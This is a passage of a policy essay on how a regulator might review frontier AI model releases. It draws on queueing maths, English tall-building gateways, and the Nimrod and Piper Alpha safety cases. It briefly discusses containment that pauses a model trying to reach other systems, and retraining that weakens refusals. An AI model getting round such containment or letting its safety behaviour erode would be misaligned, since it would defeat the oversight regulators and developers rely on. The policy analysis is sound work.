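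The company can renew the evidence for refusals and alignment with longer tests. It needs a different argument for the two claims that fail. It can no longer say that the model is incapable of a cyberattack, so it might claim instead that the model works in a closed environment and that software pauses it whenever it tries to reach another system. Nobody outside the company has examined this new safeguard, so the regulator should review it before version 1.1 goes into use. The company could also raise the limit to one hour first and collect evidence while people still check the work often.

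A reasonable general rule from the example is that a change report is enough if every claim still holds or needs only new results from the same kind of test. If the developer has to replace one kind of argument with another, the affected part of the safety case is new, and the work should wait for the regulator's conclusions.

### Why "unchanged" is hard to prove

All three shortcuts assume that a developer can tell which parts of a system a change has not affected. At a chemical site this is usually possible, because a new pump at the loading bay does not alter the steel in a tank across the road. A model has no such separation, because the same weights contribute to many kinds of behaviour, and training that improves one can change another.

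*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that retraining a model for a narrow task may change what it refuses to do on other tasks. It describes a similar problem with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to specialise a model. Each adapter may pass its own tests, but the assumptions behind those tests can fail when several adapters are combined. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) says that even harmless-looking retraining can weaken safety behaviour. It recommends separate tests for whether the model is still safe and whether it has improved.

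If a digital fingerprint proves that the weights are identical, the claims about the bare model carry over. After any retraining, no claim about the model's behaviour should carry over automatically. In the example, the company therefore needed new evidence about refusals, even though it had only trained the model on long coding tasks. The claim about filtered data can still carry over because it describes what the company did, not what the model learned.

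The developer should therefore rerun every automated safety test after any retraining, and repeat a sample of the expensive human ones. Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below

3/n

on requests of the same kind. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If users send a million such requests a day, that would allow up to 1,000 failures a day, and the tests say nothing about kinds of request that nobody thought to include.

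## Can reviews keep pace with model releases?

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and three more models in the same family by 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a note from an independent testing firm, counts four models in seven weeks. Ireland's regulator has four months to judge a chemical company's safety report. At Google's pace, about ten more models would come out in that time.

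### How many models arrive during one review

The calculation is

N = r × T

where r is the number of releases per day and T is the length of the review in days. For Google, r is 4/49 and T is about 122, so N is about 10. Seven weeks is a short sample, and counting the three gaps between the releases instead of the releases themselves gives seven or eight.

The answer also depends on which releases the regulator reviews. Carbon, the second Gemini 4 model, ranked first on a broad capability index and made large gains over other Gemini models in coding and office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Neon, the fourth, scored only one point higher than Carbon. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, places Neon between Carbon and the smaller Hydrogen in Google's range. A regulator that reviewed only Argon and Carbon would have half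 as many cases.

A regulator that served several developers would have more releases to review. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, a combined average of one every 19 days. It counted at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers, which brings the average to about one every six days.

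| Length of review | All Google releases | Google's major versions only | Anthropic and OpenAI flagships | Flagships from all 12 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 60 days | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 90 days | 7 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Four months | 10 | 5 | 6 | 19 |

Each number in the table is also the number of reviews a regulator would have under way at once if it started every review immediately. With ten teams, it could review ten Google models at the same time. Each model would come out four months later, but Google could still release models as often as before.

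Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that AI models have a half-life in use of six weeks, based on data from Vercel, which hosts web applications. At that rate, a model would keep only about 13% of its traffic after four months. Vercel's customers are software teams that can switch models easily, so the figure may be too short for other users. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 60 days later, so a 60-day review of Opus 5 that began on its release date would have ended the day Opus 5.5 came out.

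### Why a busy reviewer is a slow one

On 22 September, OpenAI released two models and Anthropic released one. If a single team had been reviewing both companies' models one at a time, two of the three would have had to wait, even if the team had been idle the week before.

If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to decision:

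W = S / (1 − S/A)

S is the average time one review takes and A is the average gap between new cases. With a gap of 19 days, as for Anthropic and OpenAI together, the results are:

| Average review | Share of time the team is busy | Average time from submission to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 days | 50% | 19 days |
| 15 days | 79% | 71 days |
| 17 days | 89% | 162 days |
| 18 days | 95% | 342 days |

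Adding two days to a 15-day review more than doubles the total delay. A second team, taking cases from the same queue, would cut the delay for 17-day reviews from 162 days to about 21. Each team would then be idle more than half the time, and a finance ministry might well close one to save money.

Real developers don't submit at random times, and a regulator could take urgent cases first, so these figures are only rough. But delays rise steeply in almost any queue as it nears full capacity, as British builders have recently experienced.

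### The gateways for tall buildings

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which created the Building Safety Regulator and set hold points, called gateways, for tall residential buildings in England. At gateway 2, a developer must get the regulator's approval before construction starts. At gateway 3, it must get a completion certificate before residents move in. The regulator explained in evidence to Parliament that, under the old rules, builders could start without waiting for anyone to approve their plans. Gateway 2 is similar to the Irish permission for chemical sites.

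*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* give the regulator 12 weeks to decide an application for a new building, unless the applicant agrees in writing to a longer period. The limit for work on an existing building is eight weeks. About 18 months after the rules began, the average wait was 36 weeks, according to the trade magazine *Building*. By October 2025, the median wait for new buildings was 43 weeks, and 48 weeks in London.

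Andy Roe, who was about to chair the regulator's new board, gave those last figures to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee and did not defend them. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) records his explanation. The regulator put together a new team of inspectors and engineers for every application, borrowing them from councils, fire services and private firms. The team needed five or six weeks to convene, which used up almost half of the 12 weeks. Its members had other jobs, and the regulator did not control their time. Only the most senior grade of building inspector could do the work, and about 450 were practising in the country.

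Applicants caused some of the delay. The regulator rejected 40% of applications at the first check, often because they lacked basic information that the law requires. Each later request for information could add several weeks. The regulator's guidance had also come out late, because the detailed regulations were about a year behind schedule. Then one private inspection company collapsed and another failed to register, and 50 partly built towers passed to the regulator without proper records.

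In August 2025 the Building Safety Regulator opened an "innovation unit" with its own inspectors and engineers, so that a team was already in place when an application arrived. The regulator sent batches of 20 to 40 applications to large engineering firms, and approved more projects on condition that the developer settled minor details later. Housing Today reports that the unit cut approval times for new buildings nearly in half in its first year. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* gives a median approval time of 20 weeks for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. The regulator approved 95% of the new-building applications it decided, up from 39% when the unit opened.

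That is a large improvement, though 20 weeks is still well over the legal limit. Repairs such as removing dangerous cladding took even longer to approve, at 32 weeks, and internal refurbishments took 30 weeks, up from 28 in the spring.

The approval rates also exclude applications that never reach a decision. Between April and June 2026, the Building Safety Regulator closed 536 applications for internal work, and more than half of them (299) were invalid or withdrawn. Using the same formula as above, the regulator estimated that 43 new applications a week, at 28 weeks each, would give it about 1,200 open internal-work cases. It had 952, probably because so many applications left the process early.

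Deadlines can cause rushes too. Developers hurried to apply before a new levy took effect on 1 October 2026, submitting 64 applications for higher-risk buildings in September, compared with 17 in July and six in October. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) puts the total caseload at 1,706 in early October, about 200 more than in June. A law that required permission to train frontier models would give AI companies the same reason to hurry, and reviews would probably be slowest in its first year.

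Gateway 3, the final assessment, has barely been tested. Three years after the regime began, no new building that passed gateway 2 has reached it. The cases so far are mostly refurbishments, and approval takes a median of 21 weeks. If new towers wait that long for approval, their finished flats will stand empty in the meantime.

The Lords committee supported the extra scrutiny but called the delays "unacceptable", partly because they kept people in unsafe buildings. It warned that residents were waiting longer for dangerous cladding to be removed (FIA, *Building Safety Regulator Delays “unacceptable” Asserts House of Lords Committee*, 2025). An AI regulator could make the same mistake by delaying a jailbreak fix along with every other change. Developers should be free to tighten a safeguard, or go back to a version the regulator has already reviewed, and report it afterwards.

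### Who would do the reviewing?

The Building Safety Regulator had 152 of its own staff and 493 outsiders working on applications at some point between April and June 2026. AI regulators have started with far fewer people. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had just over 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had about 125 people, who also dealt with the rest of the AI Act. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies.

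The American role may grow. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test models from across the industry. Either would have to compete for staff with AI companies, which pay very well. England struggled to find enough building inspectors, even though that profession is much older, so AI evaluators may well be hard to find too.

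The workload may also grow as AI does more of the work of building models. Anthropic estimated that Claude could lead less than 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% by August, according to 新智元. If AI speeds up model development, a regulator that works at human speed will fall further behind each year. Reviewers can also use AI, for instance to search millions of logs for signs of trouble. They would have to be careful about relying on a model from the company they are reviewing, since it might share the faults they are looking for.

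### What does a review buy?

Long waits might be worth it if reviews prevented accidents, and the building regime offers some evidence that reviews at least change designs. At the planning stage, before gateway 2, HSE objected to 57% of applications on fire safety grounds in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Some of that fall came from new guidance that tall blocks should have two staircases, but the Building Safety Regulator also credits scrutiny with making designers think about fire earlier. In one case, an inspector found several faults in the fire safety systems of a finished building, and the regulator kept residents out until the developer had fixed them.

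Nobody can yet say whether this has reduced deaths. And a safety case can go badly wrong even when everyone completes the paperwork.

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review of 2009 that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before the accident, and Haddon-Cave found that a competent one would have revealed the danger. The company had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and treated the safety case as a paper exercise.

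An AI company could easily reason in the same way about a model that its staff have used for months without a disaster.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the more general criticism that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that most writing on safety cases consists of opinions and instructions, with hardly any data on whether safety cases work.

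The accident record doesn't settle it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases for offshore installations, and no British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. But Britain also changed the regulator and required new emergency valves, and such disasters are rare in any case. If one would otherwise happen every 25 years on average, the chance of going 30 years without one by luck alone would be

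e^(−30/25) ≈ 0.30

or 30%. COMAH has failures of its own. The Buncefield fuel depot, an upper-tier site, exploded in December 2005 after a gauge stuck on a petrol tank and the backup switch did not work. More than 40 people were injured.

Defenders reply that these are examples of safety cases done badly. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to have the people who run the equipment write them in a shorter form, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. They think a safety case avoids becoming a formality if it is based on risk management throughout development. They also think a good safety case already does what Ryan Greenblatt says developers should do, which is to gather evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion.

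That is a fair defence of the method, but it gives little reassurance that companies will apply it well, since the people who wrote the Nimrod case also had good guidance. Leveson's point suggests a cheap precaution: paying a second team to attack the safety case and send its findings to the regulator unedited. This adds some work to each review and slightly worsens the staffing problem, but a fast review of a safety case that nobody has tried to break would be of little use.

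### Shortening the wait

Developers could submit their evidence in stages while training a model. The building regulator is moving this way. HBD Online's *Lords call for changes to Building Safety Regulator approvals* describes a proposal to settle critical fire and structural features early and secondary details later. Judith Hackitt, whose review led to the original gateways, supports adding more stages. Suppose a model's review takes 60 days, and 45 of those concern data filtering, security and other matters that the company settles before training ends. The company would then wait only 15 days after training. Reviewers would still have as much to read, and more if the plans kept changing, so staging would do little for an overloaded regulator.

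Evaluators placed inside a company save time because they already know its systems, have access to them and can watch a problem develop, whereas the building regulator's borrowed teams needed weeks to convene. But a team inside Anthropic can't help when OpenAI has three models waiting. In the earlier example, two teams sharing one queue took about 21 days per case. If each team worked for only one of two equally busy companies, the average would be about 31 days. Embedding evaluators would therefore have to save at least ten days per review to be faster, which seems likely for a complicated company.

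The main concern about embedded evaluators is their independence rather than speed. They may come to share their hosts' views, and the hosts currently decide how much they can see. A law could give them a right of access, let them report directly to the regulator, and require them to move to another company every couple of years.

A regulator could also examine the developer instead of each model. The Building Safety Regulator would like more power to work this way. If it finds that a landlord's staff lack training, it can order a remedy only at the building it inspected, even if the landlord has 50 others. AI companies use the same test environments, access controls and monitoring for many models, and Anthropic's missing filters and leaky test environments were failures of the company more than of any one model. One thorough inspection a year could cover most of this, but the inspector would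 still need test results for each new model to know what it can do.

The largest saving would come from requiring a full review only for big steps in capability. For example, if Carbon had been reviewed, Neon would not have needed another full review under a rule that required one only for a gain of at least five points on the index. But the index measures how well a model does a task, not how cheaply or quickly. Neon takes about 21 minutes per task against Carbon's 36, according to Artificial Analysis, so a criminal could complete about 70% more tasks in a day. The rule would need a second trigger for large falls in cost or time per task, and a third for dangerous skills that a general index might miss.

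These measures work best together. Suppose four developers each take two large steps a year, and embedded evaluators have read enough beforehand that the final review takes 30 days. A case would arrive about every 46 days, and a modest organisation with two teams sharing the queue would decide it in about 34 days on average, which is a tolerable wait. If all four developers took large steps as often as Google did in the autumn of 2026, a case would arrive every six days. Five teams would be almost fully occupied, and the regulator would need six or seven to keep the delay reasonable.

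### The race

AI companies can object that any wait gives the market to competitors that don't have to wait. No board would volunteer to hold a model back for 12 weeks while competitors kept releasing theirs. On Vercel's figures, a model's traffic halves every six weeks, so three-quarters of it would have moved to newer models by the time the company released its own.

If a rule makes every developer wait 12 weeks, customers get each generation later, but no company's model is older than its rivals' when it comes out. The leaders keep their lead, and each can take precautions that it could not have taken alone. This is a good argument for a common rule, as long as the waits are equal. In an overloaded queue, one company might get its answer in 20 days and its rival in 160, purely because it applied first, and the rival would have a legitimate grievance. The rule should therefore set a fixed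 period for everyone, with enough reviewers to meet it.

It should also specify what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. The developer could reasonably go ahead with a small update, but a model that is much more capable should stay on hold, because otherwise a government could abolish the review by cutting the regulator's budget.

Other countries are a harder problem. An American rule wouldn't bind the Chinese developers of those 28 flagship models, and at least one is close behind. Artificial Analysis found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Google's Carbon on a test of office-style work in October. Siegler noted in August that no formal agreement to slow down existed even among the companies. A wait of a month or so probably wouldn't set a leading country back much, particularly if it also stops thieves from taking the weights. A 43-week wait, like the one for English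 tower blocks in 2025, could lose it the lead, and legislators would be under great pressure to scrap the whole system.
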